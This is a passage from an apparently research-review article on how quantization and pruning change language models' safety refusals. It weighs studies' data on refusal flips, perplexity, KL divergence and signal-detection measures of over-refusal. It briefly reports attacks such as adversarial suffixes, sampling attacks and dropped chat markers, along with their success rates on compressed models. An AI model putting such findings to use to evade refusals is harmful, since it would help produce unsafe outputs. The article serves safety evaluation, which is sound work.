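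Xu and colleagues write that low-bit caches can "silently destroy safety alignment", which is too strong for the cases where perplexity barely changed. On AdvBench, every loss of more than 40% of refusals came with a perplexity about five times the baseline's or higher, so anyone checking perplexity would have caught the worst failures. Mistral-7B's 15.2% loss also doesn't subtract the refusals it gained. The baseline refused 328 of the 520 prompts. The compressed model answered 50 of those but refused 44 that the baseline had answered, so its refusal rate only fell from 63.1% to 61.9%. Mixtral-8x7B lost more than a tenth of its original refusals after 4-bit rounding, but its refusal rate stayed at 72.7%. For these two models, the overall refusal rate would have shown almost as little of the change as perplexity did.

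Some of these changes in refusal may require only a slight disturbance to the model. With an 8-bit cache, Mistral-7B's perplexity matched the baseline's to two decimal places, but the model still lost 2.7% of its refusals.

LLaMA's refusal rate rose from 93.1% to 96.3% as its perplexity climbed to 31, but this doesn't prove that its refusal behavior was preserved. A damaged model can look safe because it fails to write a usable answer. People who checked a sample of WildGuard's labels were told to count garbled replies as refusals.

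Most of these experiments simulated a small cache by rounding the numbers and immediately expanding them again. Xu and colleagues also tested Qwen-2.5-7B in vLLM, a program for serving models to many users. The model lost 30.3% of its refusals with one of vLLM's 8-bit cache formats, which keeps fewer significant digits than rounding to evenly spaced values does, compared with 0.2% with the simulated 8-bit cache.

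### Whether refusal depends on fragile directions

At each layer, a model represents what it has read as a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow in a high-dimensional space. Earlier research found that refusal depends on only a few directions in this space. Xu and colleagues argue that the arrow extends only slightly in those directions, so a small amount of rounding noise can obscure refusal while leaving most of the representation intact.

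To state this precisely, let h be the arrow, d the number of dimensions and σ² the average squared noise in each dimension. The refusal directions form a smaller space S with r dimensions, and h_S is the part of the arrow that lies in it. The signal-to-noise ratios are

SNR_full = ‖h‖² / (dσ²)

SNR_S = ‖h_S‖² / (rσ²) = α · SNR_full

where α = (‖h_S‖² / r) / (‖h‖² / d) compares the average signal strength, or energy, in a refusal direction with the average over all directions.

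Suppose a representation has 1,000 dimensions with a total energy of 1,000, and the noise in each dimension is 0.01. Overall, the signal is 100 times as strong as the noise. But if two refusal directions have a combined energy of only 0.02, α is 0.01, and the noise in those directions is as strong as the signal. Perplexity depends on the whole representation, so on this account it would hardly change.

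The algebra is sound, but the result depends entirely on α. Xu and colleagues' proof shows that having few refusal directions makes refusal fragile only if those directions also have less energy than average. Their figure of refusal being 100 to 1,000 times more vulnerable comes from assuming that α lies between 0.001 and 0.01. They chose that range to fit the gap between perplexity and refusal, without measuring α.

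The measured rounding error along the refusal direction was 7.50 in one layer of Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.91 in one layer of Mistral-7B. The refusal direction is the model's average representation of harmful prompts minus its average representation of harmless ones. These figures measure the noise but not the signal, so they can't be used to estimate α. On a logarithmic scale, more than half of the eightfold difference between the models reflects Qwen's larger overall error, 131.7 against 29.2. Qwen's perplexity also rose very sharply, whereas the argument is meant to explain losses of refusal that barely change perplexity, like Mistral's.

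Better evidence comes from changing which numbers share a rounding step. As with blocks of weights, the largest number sets the step, so small numbers that share it can lose most of their detail. Xu and colleagues rounded one layer of Mistral-7B's cache to 3 bits. The model lost 22.3% of its AdvBench refusals when the whole layer shared one step, but only 6.7% when each position in the key and value vectors had its own. Refusal in Mistral therefore seems to rely partly on small numbers that coarse rounding wipes out. Other abilities may rely on them too, so the experiment doesn't establish that refusal is more fragile than they are.

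LLaMA-3.1-8B is hard to reconcile with the argument because its perplexity broke down long before its refusals did. Xu and colleagues respond that the effect of noise depends on its size relative to the margin. In their simplified model, a refusal with margin m flips with probability Φ(−m/σ), where σ measures the noise that reaches the refusal decision. *The Vulnerability Window* uses the same formula for reward models. A model with wide margins can therefore keep refusing even when the noise is strong. Including the margin makes the theory more plausible but less useful for prediction, because either a low α or a narrow margin would produce a loss of refusals that perplexity barely registers.

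### Whether KL divergence is a better measure

Dutta and colleagues recommend reporting KL divergence alongside perplexity. KL divergence compares the two models' full next-token probabilities at each position, not just the probability of the token in the text. It is never negative, so gains at one token cannot offset losses at another. Across the models and quantization schemes they tested on MMLU, KL divergence and flips ranked the compressed models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

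Felicio worked out how KL divergence relates to the number of next-token choices that change. If compression shifts a model's scores by a small amount ε, the margins between tokens shift in proportion to ε, but KL divergence grows with ε². The share of changed choices should therefore grow with the square root of KL divergence, so quadrupling the divergence would roughly double the changes. Felicio's measurements fit this well for divergences between 0.001 and 0.25 nats, a range that includes most 4-bit builds.

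The size of the effect depends heavily on the text. The share of changed choices divided by √KL ranged from 0.130 to 0.565 across 54 combinations of model and text, so a reported divergence of 0.01 could mean that anywhere from 1.3% to 5.7% of choices changed. Most of this variation arises because the reported divergence is an average over tokens. For example, two texts of 100 tokens can both have an average divergence of 0.01. If every token in the first has a divergence of 0.01, the average square root is 0.1. If one token in the second has a divergence of 1 and the rest have none, the average square root is 0.01. The first text should therefore contain about ten times as many changed choices.

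Felicio prefers *total variation*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities. Its average over a text was close to the share of changed choices, with a median ratio of 1.05. When builds were compared across different models and texts, KL divergence ranked the wrong build ahead in 10.8% of pairs, and total variation did so in 1.3%. Within one model and one text, KL divergence almost always ranked the builds correctly.

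Averaging over many tokens also dilutes KL divergence and total variation. In the earlier example, where the probability of refusing fell from 0.55 to 0.45, the KL divergence at that token is 0.02 nats and the total variation is 0.10. Averaged over 100,000 tokens, that change contributes only 0.0000002 nats and 0.000001. KL divergence barely changes here because it is least sensitive to small shifts between two nearly equal choices, which are the shifts that flip a close decision.

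Both measures also describe only the text used to compute them. Felicio used maths problems, multiple-choice questions, Wikipedia and computer code, with no harmful requests, so we can't tell from the results how well either measure predicts refusal. Even on this material, the number of changed choices is a poor guide to their effect on accuracy. Felicio compared two pruned copies of Gemma-3-4B with the same divergence on grade-school maths and nearly the same share of changed choices. One lost 33.3 points of accuracy, while the other, made with Wanda, gained 4.8.

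Measuring divergence on harmful prompts, at the first few tokens of each reply, would avoid most of these problems. But it requires running both models on those prompts, and Felicio advises anyone who can run both models on the task to count the changed decisions directly.

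## Tests of whether stable quality means stable safety

Anyone who accepts a build because its quality scores held is assuming that its safety held too. This assumption can fail, since Xu and colleagues found that Mistral-7B with a 4-bit cache kept its quality but lost refusals. In practice, it matters more how often the assumption fails, and finding out requires testing many builds for both quality and safety.

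*Beyond Perplexity* (Xu, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) showed that safety scores can also conflict. It tested four pruning and three quantization methods on Llama 2 and a fine-tuned version of it. As pruning removed more weights, toxicity scores fell because the text was breaking down and the classifiers rated broken English as harmless. On questions that make a model choose between social groups, bias mostly stayed level or grew, and the changes varied by group. Quantization affected these results much less than pruning did.

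### A matrix of 51 rows

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested the rule on refusals in six models from the Llama, Qwen, Phi and Mistral families. Each of the 51 rows of data is one model in one format. Forty are GGUF files, ranging from 16 bits down to Q2_K, and the rest are five AWQ and six GPTQ builds at 4 bits. Six of the GGUF files serve as baselines, which leaves 45 compressed builds to judge. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 134 v3* (2026), an unsigned report on the same 51 rows, supplies many of the details, including that the baselines of the two largest models were 8-bit files.

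The quality battery has 735 ordinary prompts per row, including summaries, questions, code and creative writing. Kadadekar scored the replies in three ways. BERTScore measures how close a reply is in meaning to a reference answer, ROUGE-L measures how much of the reference's wording the reply repeats in the same order, and a coherence score compares sentences by meaning. The safety battery has 468 prompts: 100 from AdvBench, 120 jailbreak attempts, 50 questions that invite common misconceptions, and 198 on social bias.

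Kadadekar calls a build *hidden-danger* if its quality fell by no more than 2 points while its refusal rate fell by at least 10 points. A *near-hidden-danger* build lost as many refusals, but its quality could fall by up to 5 points. Nine builds were hidden-danger and one was near-hidden-danger. Seven of the nine were among the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds. The other four AWQ and GPTQ builds also lost refusals but failed the quality condition. None of the 22 GGUF builds from Q8_0 down to Q4_K_M was in either category.

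The table lists all ten rows. The refusal column that defines the categories comes from a detector. The last column gives the rates assigned by a judge model, Google's Gemma 3 12B, where Banterhearts lists them.

| Build | BERTScore change | Refusals, detector | Refusals, judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, GPTQ | +8.5 | 93.6% → 25.5% | 100% → 55.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, AWQ | +8.3 | 93.6% → 31.8% | 100% → 62.6% |
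| Phi-2, GPTQ | +3.2 | 58.6% → 3.2% | 70.0% → 41.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AWQ | −0.8 | 76.4% → 53.6% | 100% → 77.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GPTQ | 0.0 | 76.4% → 55.5% | 100% → 78.2% |
| Mistral-7B, AWQ | −1.5 | 23.6% → 7.7% | – |
| Mistral-7B, GPTQ | −0.3 | 23.6% → 11.4% | – |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Q3_K_S | +1.0 | 93.6% → 80.0% | 100% → 96.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Q2_K | +2.4 | 93.2% → 80.9% | 99.8% → 96.1% |
| Mistral-7B, Q2_K (near) | −2.1 | 23.6% → 12.3% | 91.3% → 82.9% |

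Of 220 harmful prompts, the baseline Llama-3.2-3B refused 168 and its GPTQ build refused 122. The refusal rate fell by 20.9 points while BERTScore did not change, so someone who checked only BERTScore would have had no reason to look further. For the GPTQ build of Llama-3.2-1B, refusals fell from 206 to 56 while BERTScore rose by 8.5 points, so the same check would have made the build look like an upgrade.

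### Why the correlations change sign

Kadadekar took 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure and calculated the correlation separately within each model. Every pairing had a positive correlation in some models and a negative one in others, which weakens the case for using stable quality even as a rough sign of stable safety.

The relationship between text quality and refusals can differ from model to model. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the builds that lost the most refusals also wrote much worse text, and Banterhearts reports a correlation of +0.94 between BERTScore and refusal. GPTQ, for example, cut the model's refusal rate by 48 points and its BERTScore by 13. In Llama-3.2-1B, the builds with the fewest refusals had the highest BERTScores, and the correlation was −0.28.

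Pooling models like these can produce a correlation that is true of none of them. The extreme case is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every group reverses when someone combines the groups. Here is an invented example with two models:

| | Quality score | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, baseline | 80 | 90% |
| Model A, first build | 82 | 80% |
| Model A, second build | 84 | 70% |
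| Model B, baseline | 60 | 50% |
| Model B, first build | 62 | 40% |
| Model B, second build | 64 | 30% |

Within each model, refusals fall whenever quality rises, so the correlation between them is −1. Across all six rows it is +0.85, because model A scores higher than model B on both measures. A developer who saw only the pooled figure would conclude that high quality goes with safety, although compression moved the two in opposite directions in both models.

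Kadadekar's data are less clear-cut, because the relationship between BERTScore and refusal also differs between models. The pooled correlation was +0.12 in Banterhearts' analysis. It fell to −0.20 when the Q2_K builds were excluded and rose to +0.49 when Llama-3.2-1B was excluded instead.

The 36 sign changes are weaker evidence than they seem. Each correlation rests on about five to eight builds, and of the six that Banterhearts lists for BERTScore and refusal, only the +0.94 is clearly different from zero. If quality and safety were unrelated, and each of the six models had a positive or negative correlation by chance, 97% of pairings would show both signs. All 36 would do so about one time in three, or more often because the pairings overlap. The result is therefore consistent with quality and safety having no dependable relationship, which would be enough to make the rule unreliable.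 It doesn't establish that they move in opposite directions in particular model families. Kadadekar treats the signs as a rough screen and puts more weight on the individual hidden-danger rows.

### How strong the hidden-danger evidence is

The size of the losses depends on whether the detector or the judge labels the replies. The detector looks for about 15 phrases, and Banterhearts notes that it misses contractions such as "I can't". A build that refuses in wording the detector doesn't recognize therefore loses points as if it had complied. By the judge's labels, five of the nine hidden-danger builds still lost more than 20 points. The two GGUF builds among the nine lost fewer than 4 points, so they would no longer qualify as hidden-danger builds.

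Banterhearts' tables omit the judge's figures for the two Mistral builds. Kadadekar reports that the largest judged change in any AWQ build was 56.8 points, which is more than the three smaller models lost. One of the 7-billion-weight builds may therefore have done much worse under the judge than under the detector.

Kadadekar also had a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabel 11,470 replies. It agreed with the first judge on 89.9% of them, and Kadadekar reports that none of the ten rows changed category. That result is hard to reconcile with a 10-point threshold on judged refusals, since three of the ten rows already fall short of it on Gemma's labels. The check seems to support the judges' labels, but it doesn't test the detector-based column that defines the categories.

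The rising quality scores are also a problem. Banterhearts attributes them to builds that stop refusing and write long, fluent answers to harmful prompts, which score well on text quality. But the quality scores come from a separate set of ordinary tasks, where there should be little to refuse. ROUGE-L rose by 27.3 points in the GPTQ build of Llama-3.2-1B and by 17.7 points in the GPTQ build of Llama-3.2-3B, whose BERTScore had stayed level. There is no obvious reason why rounding weights to 4 bits would improve summaries that much, so something else about the replies, perhaps their length or format, probably changed.

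Differences in software may explain some of the loss of refusals. The GGUF files, including the baselines, ran in Ollama, while the AWQ and GPTQ builds ran in Transformers, the usual Python toolkit. According to Banterhearts, the prompts were the same, but the two programs can differ in how they add the markers that separate a user's request from the model's reply, and missing markers can weaken refusal. In *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) attacked the uncompressed Llama-2-7B by varying how it picks its tokens. The attack succeeded on 0.6% of attempts with the markers and 27% without them, though the markers made almost no difference in Llama-3-8B. Running the refusal test on Kadadekar's 16-bit models in Transformers as well would show how much of the loss comes from compression.

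Kadadekar did use 16-bit models in that toolkit to look for changes inside the networks. The refusal direction stayed almost the same in every AWQ and GPTQ build, with a cosine similarity above 0.97. Neurons that respond differently to harmful prompts had 1.39 times as much rounding error as other neurons, but this was equally true of builds outside the hidden-danger category. Neither measurement explains why some builds stopped refusing, so the software explanation remains possible but unconfirmed.

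The thresholds are Kadadekar's own choice. The quality condition limits only how far a score may fall, so a build whose score rises by 8 points still counts as having stable quality. This reasonably reflects how people approve builds, since nobody rejects one because its score rose, but it is weaker evidence that the model's ordinary behaviour stayed the same. If a rise of more than 2 points also disqualified a row, five of the nine would remain: both 4-bit builds of Llama-3.2-3B, both of Mistral-7B, and the Q3_K_S build of Llama-3.2-1B.

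All six models have fewer than eight billion weights, and Kadadekar does not extend the conclusion to larger ones. Even with these limits, someone who ran these AWQ and GPTQ builds in this software and judged them by BERTScore would have approved several that had lost a fifth or more of their refusals.

### A screen based on how refusals begin

Builds that refused less often also tended to word their refusals differently. The Llama-3.2-1B baseline usually opened its refusals with the same few words, while refusals from its 4-bit builds were longer and had more varied openings. Phi-2's most common opening changed from an apology to the start of a numbered answer.

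Kadadekar turned this into a score, the Refusal Template Stability Index. It uses four features of a model's refusals: the share that begin with the most common opening, the share whose opening is unique, how evenly the openings are spread, and the average length. For each feature i, φᵢ is the size of the change from the baseline, scaled so that the smallest change in the matrix is 0 and the largest is 1. The score is

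RTSI = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + w₃φ₃ + w₄φ₄

where each weight wᵢ is proportional to the strength of that feature's correlation with lost refusals. Kadadekar labels builds below 0.10 as low risk and sends the rest for safety testing. This put 23 of the 45 builds in the low-risk group and caught all ten hidden-danger and near-hidden-danger rows. The GPTQ build of Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.43. Using only the share of unique openings would have caught nine of the ten.

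The perfect result comes from the same data that Kadadekar used to design the screen. As a check, Kadadekar left out one build at a time, recalculated the weights and scaling from the other 44, and scored the missing build. The screen again caught all ten. But the choice of features and the 0.10 cutoff still came from the full set, and the calculation still included other builds of the same model. A harder test would leave out a whole model or use outside data, but Kadadekar searched and found no public collection of full refusals from several compressed versions of one model.

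Even if the screen works elsewhere, it may not save much effort. It requires refusals from both the baseline and the build, so the evaluator must have run both on harmful prompts. Counting the lost refusals then takes little extra work. The screen might be more useful as a sign that a build's wording has drifted and a phrase-based detector is no longer reliable.

### Evidence for and against a general loss of safety

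A larger experiment had much more favourable results for 4-bit versions. Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, tested nine chat models from six families at 16 bits, with 8-bit GPTQ and with 4-bit AWQ. They also varied the temperature, which controls how randomly each token is picked, from 0 to 1. Six judge models labelled about 322,000 replies. The main measure was the attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that draw a harmful answer.

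At 4 bits, the attack success rate stayed the same or fell in seven of the nine models. It rose clearly only in SmolLM3-3B, from 18.5% to 36.0%, and that model had the weakest safety before quantization. Raising the temperature made vulnerable models much less consistent from one attempt to the next, but combining it with quantization did not do systematically more damage than their separate effects would suggest. Prasad and Pal conclude that standard 4-bit and 8-bit quantization can be reasonable for models with strong safety training. Their averages are better evidence about overall risk than about whether each model still refused the same prompts.

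Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found instead, in *Q-resafe*, that safety got worse in both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B under all four methods they tried. The utility column below gives MT-Bench scores out of ten.

| Llama-2-7B | Attack success, 8-bit | Attack success, 4-bit | Utility, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWQ | 39.1% | 42.4% | 6.51 |
| AQLM | 17.1% | 18.5% | 6.40 |
| LLM-QAT | 15.1% | 16.9% | 6.71 |
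| QLoRA | 41.7% | 42.3% | 6.40 |

The original model had an attack success rate of 0.3% and a utility score of 6.65. In these results, stable quality was a very poor guide to stable safety, especially for LLM-QAT, which scored higher than the original on utility while its attack success rate rose by more than 16 percentage points.

The right baseline for AWQ is 29.8%, not 0.3%. Chen and colleagues tested the AWQ builds under an attack that varies how the model picks its tokens, and 29.8% was the original model's rate under that attack. The rise at 4 bits was therefore 12.6 points, not 42. For Gemma-7B, the matching rate rose from 9.4% to 17.9%.

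The other three methods fine-tune the model as part of compressing it. For the results in the table, they used ten harmless conversations. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which slight fine-tuning weakened the safety of uncompressed models, and their own figures suggest that fine-tuning also did much of the damage here. Going from 8 bits to 4 makes each rounding step about 16 times as large, yet attack success rose by less than 2 points for all three methods. A 16-bit model with the same fine-tuning would have shown how much of the damage was due to rounding. When the ten examples contained harmful instructions and answers, attack success at 4 bits rose to between 71% and 85% for these methods, so anyone who uses one needs to know what data went into it.

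### Refusal in pruned models

Pruning is a harsher form of compression, and its outcome also depends on the method and the attack. Chhabra and Khalili removed half the weights of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. They used magnitude pruning, which deletes the smallest weights, and Wanda, which they ran once with general instructions as sample text and once with harmful requests that the model had refused. They tested the pruned models on 100 AdvBench prompts and counted every reply without a refusal phrase as a successful attack. The table gives the results for Llama-2-7B.

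| Version | Plain prompts, no markers | Adversarial suffix | Varied sampling, with markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 16% | 9% | 0.6% |
| Wanda, general sample text | 17% | 24% | 2.2% |
| Wanda, refusals as sample text | 17% | 13% | 0% |
| Magnitude pruning | 60% | 35% | 1% |

An adversarial suffix is text that an attacker adds to the end of a prompt to stop the model from refusing. Wanda seemed to do no harm on plain prompts, but with general sample text it left the model much more vulnerable to these suffixes. In Llama-3-8B, the same version of Wanda raised the suffixes' success rate from 1% to 13%. Using refusals as sample text reduced the damage in both models.

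The 60% for magnitude pruning is less alarming because attacks on the same pruned model succeeded only 1% of the time with the conversation markers in place. A quality check would probably have raised concerns as well, since the magnitude-pruned model averaged 53.6% across five ordinary tasks, against 61.2% for Wanda with general sample text. Wanda's weakness to suffixes is closer to a failure that a quality check would miss.

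Chhabra and Khalili argue that pruning harms refusal more than quantization does because it changes the refusal direction. The direction's cosine similarity to the original was at least 0.99 in their quantized models and between 0.34 and 0.90 in their pruned ones. But their own results don't fit this explanation well. Pruning Llama-2 using Wanda, with refusals as sample text, changed the refusal direction almost as much as magnitude pruning did (cosine similarity of 0.35 against 0.34), yet attacks with plain prompts succeeded 17% of the time rather than 60%. In Kadadekar's quantized models, the direction stayed intact but many refusals disappeared. Like a stable quality score, a preserved refusal direction therefore doesn't guarantee that a compressed model will still refuse harmful requests.

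### Why the findings disagree

The quantization method alone cannot explain the disagreement, because three studies that tested AWQ at 4 bits got different results. Kadadekar found fewer refusals in all five AWQ builds, and Chen and colleagues found more successful attacks in both of theirs. In seven of Prasad and Pal's nine AWQ builds, attacks succeeded no more often than before quantization.

Differences between models probably explain some of it. SmolLM3-3B fits the idea that weak safety training breaks first, as one would expect if its refusals have narrow margins. Llama-3.2-1B does not fit, because its baseline refused every harmful prompt according to the judge, yet its 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ builds lost more than a third of those refusals. A high refusal rate before compression therefore does not prove that a model's refusals have wide margins.

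The larger differences may come from other things that changed along with the weights. Chen and colleagues' biggest increases come from tests that either combined compression with fine-tuning or compared a build under attack with a baseline that faced no attack. Kadadekar's biggest losses come from tests that changed the software as well as compressing the model. When Kadadekar ran both versions in the same program, the results look much more like Prasad and Pal's. From Q8_0 down to Q4_K_M, no build's judged refusal rate moved by more than 2.73 points.

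Whether a compressed model appears safe also depends on how safety is measured. *Jagged Robustness* (2026) found that following instructions, refusing harmful requests and going along with deceptive prompts each worsened independently under quantization. In one model, deception increased at 4 bits while the replies remained coherent and still followed instructions. Two teams could therefore test the same build and disagree about its safety because they used different prompts, or because one scored replies by counting phrases and the other used judges.

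## How refusal can get worse in both directions at once

A refusal rate can hide changes just as an accuracy score can. After compression, Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B answered some AdvBench prompts they had previously refused and refused others they had previously answered, so their total refusals barely changed. A compressed model may also refuse fewer harmful requests and more harmless ones, which makes it both less safe and less useful. An average score across groups of people can also stay the same while the model treats one group worse and another better.

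### Refusals lost and gained on harmful prompts

Xu and colleagues also tested their quantized caches on 320 harmful requests from HarmBench. Mixtral-8x7B refused 37.5% of them with a full-precision cache and 38.4% with a 4-bit one, so the build looks very slightly safer. But 15.8% of its original refusals had turned into answers. These three percentages are enough to reconstruct the whole paired comparison:

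| | 4-bit cache refuses | 4-bit cache answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Baseline refuses** | 101 | 19 | 120 |
| **Baseline answers** | 22 | 178 | 200 |
| **Total** | 123 | 197 | 320 |

The build lost 19 refusals and gained 22. Nearly 13% of the prompts changed outcome, while the refusal rate moved by less than one point. The same arithmetic works for the other models:

| Model and cache | Refused before | Refused after | Lost | Gained |
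|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, 4-bit | 209 | 208 | 11 | 10 |
| Yi-1.5-34B, 4-bit | 162 | 159 | 16 | 13 |
| Yi-1.5-9B, 4-bit | 141 | 151 | 16 | 26 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, 3-bit | 120 | 115 | 40 | 35 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, 3-bit | 209 | 245 | 25 | 61 |
| Mistral-Small-24B, 3-bit | 203 | 250 | 5 | 52 |

With a 3-bit cache, Mixtral answered a third of the requests it used to refuse, but its refusal rate fell by only 1.6 points because it also began refusing requests it had answered before. These models originally refused between a third and two thirds of the HarmBench prompts, so many prompts could switch in each direction and offset one another in the overall rate.

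Whether the new refusals make up for the lost ones depends on what the prompts ask for. If the 22 requests that Mixtral newly refuses are as dangerous as the 19 it newly answers, the compressed model is about as safe as the original overall. But HarmBench prompts range from misinformation to chemical weapons, so the two groups may not be equally dangerous. Some of the new refusals may also be broken text that the judge counted as refusals. That is unlikely to explain much of Mixtral's 4-bit result, since perplexity rose only from 3.70 to 4.08, but it is more plausible at 3 bits, where perplexity reached 9.55.

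### What the conditional flip rate leaves out

Mixtral's conditional flip rate, b / (a + b), is 19 out of 120, or 15.8%. This rate excludes prompts the model didn't refuse before compression. Including them would dilute it, since the same 19 lost refusals are only 5.9% of all 320 prompts.

The rate ignores gains in refusals, so Mistral-Small with a 3-bit cache scores 2.5%, which looks like a slight loss of safety even though the model refused 47 more harmful requests than before. The rate also can't fall below zero, so randomly flipping a few close decisions raises it, even if the compressed model is no more willing to comply on average.

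The share of refusals lost also depends on how many harmful requests a model originally refused, which differs between models. With a 4-bit cache, Mistral-7B stopped refusing 23 of 114 such requests (20.2%) and Phi-3.5-mini stopped refusing 32 of 202 (15.8%). Phi's rate was lower, but it newly answered more harmful requests.

Most of this is easy to repair by reporting a second rate, c / (c + d), the share of the baseline's answers that turned into refusals. For Mixtral that is 22 out of 200, or 11.0%. If r is the baseline's refusal rate, then

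change in refusal rate = (1 − r) × (share of answers turned into refusals) − r × (conditional flip rate)

For Mixtral this gives 0.625 × 11.0% − 0.375 × 15.8%, or about +0.9 points. A stable refusal rate only means the two products are about equal. Even together, the two rates describe only the prompts in the test, so if all of those prompts are harmful, the rates can't reveal over-refusal.

### Adding harmless prompts

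Suppose, as an invented example, that a test set has 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts.

| | Baseline | Build |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts refused | 95% | 85% |
| Harmless prompts refused | 10% | 20% |
| All prompts refused | 52.5% | 52.5% |

The compressed model answers three times as many harmful requests as the baseline and refuses twice as many harmless ones, but its refusal rate across all requests is the same.

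Counting correct decisions instead of refusals would show that this build got worse, since the share of prompts it handles correctly falls from 92.5% to 82.5%. But a build that refused 85% of the harmful prompts and none of the harmless ones would match the baseline's 92.5% while answering three times as many harmful requests.

Signal detection theory replaces the single number with two. As *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) describes it, the theory models an observer who reports a signal whenever the evidence passes a threshold. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, apply it to refusal. Imagine that the model gives every prompt a score for how dangerous it looks. The scores of harmless prompts form one bell curve, those of harmful prompts form another further up the scale, and the model refuses anything above its threshold.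 Let H be the share of harmful prompts refused and F the share of harmless prompts refused. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a rate into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the centre, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. The distance between the two curves, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), measures how well the model distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones. The *criterion*, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. A lower criterion means the model refuses more readily.

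In the invented example, d′ falls from 2.93 to 1.88, while the criterion only moves from −0.18 to −0.10. The build has become worse at distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones. If it had only become more likely to comply, with d′ still at 2.93, it would have refused about 3% of harmless prompts while refusing 85% of harmful ones.

The formulas fail when a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) uses a standard correction, adding 0.5 to the number of refusals and 1 to the number of prompts before dividing. The theory assumes that both curves have the same width, which you can't check from two refusal rates alone.

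### Why noise and instructions have different effects

Random rounding noise could produce the pattern in the example. Suppose compression adds noise to each prompt's danger score but leaves the threshold unchanged. If the noise is σ times as large as the natural spread of the scores, both curves widen by a factor of √(1 + σ²). Every z value shrinks by the same factor, so all refusal rates move towards 50%. With σ = 1.2, a rate of 95% drops to about 85%, and a rate of 10% rises to about 21%. As in the margin account of flips, noise pushes scores near the threshold across it, here in both directions for both kinds of prompt.

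Instructions mostly shift the criterion and have less effect on d′. Gupta and Tanwisuth gave 13 models the same test prompts under different system prompts, which are instructions a developer places before a conversation. The average criterion was 0.30 under instructions that stressed refusing and 0.55 under instructions that stressed answering, and it rose in every model. The largest difference in d′ they report between two kinds of instruction was about 0.2. Three of the models answered no more than 30 prompts each, so their individual figures are rough.

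A developer can offset a change in the refusal criterion by changing the model's instructions. But if d′, which measures how well the model separates harmful requests from harmless ones, has fallen, moving the criterion reduces wrongful refusals only by increasing harmful answers, or the reverse.

### Harmful and harmless prompts in the cache study

XSTest suits this analysis because its unsafe prompts resemble its harmless ones. For each cache setting, Xu and colleagues report how many harmless prompts the model refused. For unsafe prompts, they report only the baseline's refusal rate and the share of those refusals that disappeared, not the number of new refusals. The refusal rate after rounding can therefore only be given as a range. The lower limit assumes the model newly refused none of the unsafe prompts it used to answer, and the upper limit assumes it refused all of them. The table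 gives the resulting ranges.

| Model and cache | Harmless refused | Unsafe refused | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B, 3-bit | 12.0% → 22.4% | 91.5% → 89.5–98.0% | 2.5 → 2.0 to 2.8 | −0.10 → −0.65 to −0.25 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 4-bit | 7.2% → 9.2% | 92.0% → 81.0–89.0% | 2.9 → 2.2 to 2.6 | 0.03 → 0.05 to 0.23 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, 3-bit | 7.6% → 30.4% | 95.0% → 88.5–93.5% | 3.1 → 1.7 to 2.0 | −0.11 → −0.50 to −0.34 |
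| Yi-1.5-9B, 2-bit | 2.0% → 85.2% | 76.5% → 34.5–58.0% | 2.8 → −1.4 to −0.8 | 0.67 → −0.62 to −0.32 |

Mistral-Small may simply have become more cautious, since its criterion dropped and d′ could be unchanged. This fits its HarmBench result, where it gained 52 refusals and lost five. The 4-bit build of Llama-3.2-3B in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) changed similarly, complying less with harmful requests but refusing more harmless prompts written like jailbreaks.

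With a 3-bit cache, LLaMA-3.1-8B got worse in both directions. Its refusal rate went up on AdvBench and HarmBench, so the change would have looked like an improvement on a test made only of harmful prompts. On XSTest, it refused four times as many harmless prompts and fewer unsafe ones, and d′ fell by at least one point. Noise alone doesn't explain this, because the refusal rate moved much further towards 50% on harmless prompts than on unsafe ones. The model seems to have become both worse at distinguishing unsafe prompts from harmless ones and more inclined to refuse.

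Phi's 4-bit result is the only one in the table without a severe rise in perplexity or a clear move towards refusing. It is also the least certain, because the model refused only five more harmless prompts than before, and each value of d′ has a standard error of about 0.2 with this many prompts.

Xu and colleagues highlight the Yi result, which is the most dramatic. The model refused 213 of the 250 harmless prompts, up from five, and lost 84 of its 153 refusals of unsafe ones, or 54.9%. They read this as a loss of the ability to tell safe prompts from unsafe ones rather than a shift in one direction. By the formulas above, both happened. The model's d′ collapsed, and its criterion moved from favouring answers to favouring refusals, since noise alone could not have raised the refusal rate on harmless prompts from 2% to above 50%.

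A negative d′ is suspicious, however, because it means the model refused harmless prompts more often than unsafe ones. All eleven models did this at 2 bits, even if we assume that each began refusing every unsafe prompt it had previously answered. At this setting the models were barely producing language, with perplexities from about 100 to 94,000. If their replies had nothing to do with the prompts, a judge given only the replies would label the same share as refusals for harmless and unsafe prompts, and d′ would be zero. But WildGuard is also given the prompt, and it probably labels nonsense differently after an unsafe request than after a harmless one. The 2-bit results are therefore poor evidence of what the models were inclined to refuse, though they are good evidence that the models stopped working.

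At 4 bits, over-refusal changed by two percentage points or less in ten of the eleven models. The exception was Qwen-2.5-7B, where it rose from 4.8% to 97.2%. Perplexity also rose sharply in that model, as it did in the worst failures on AdvBench.

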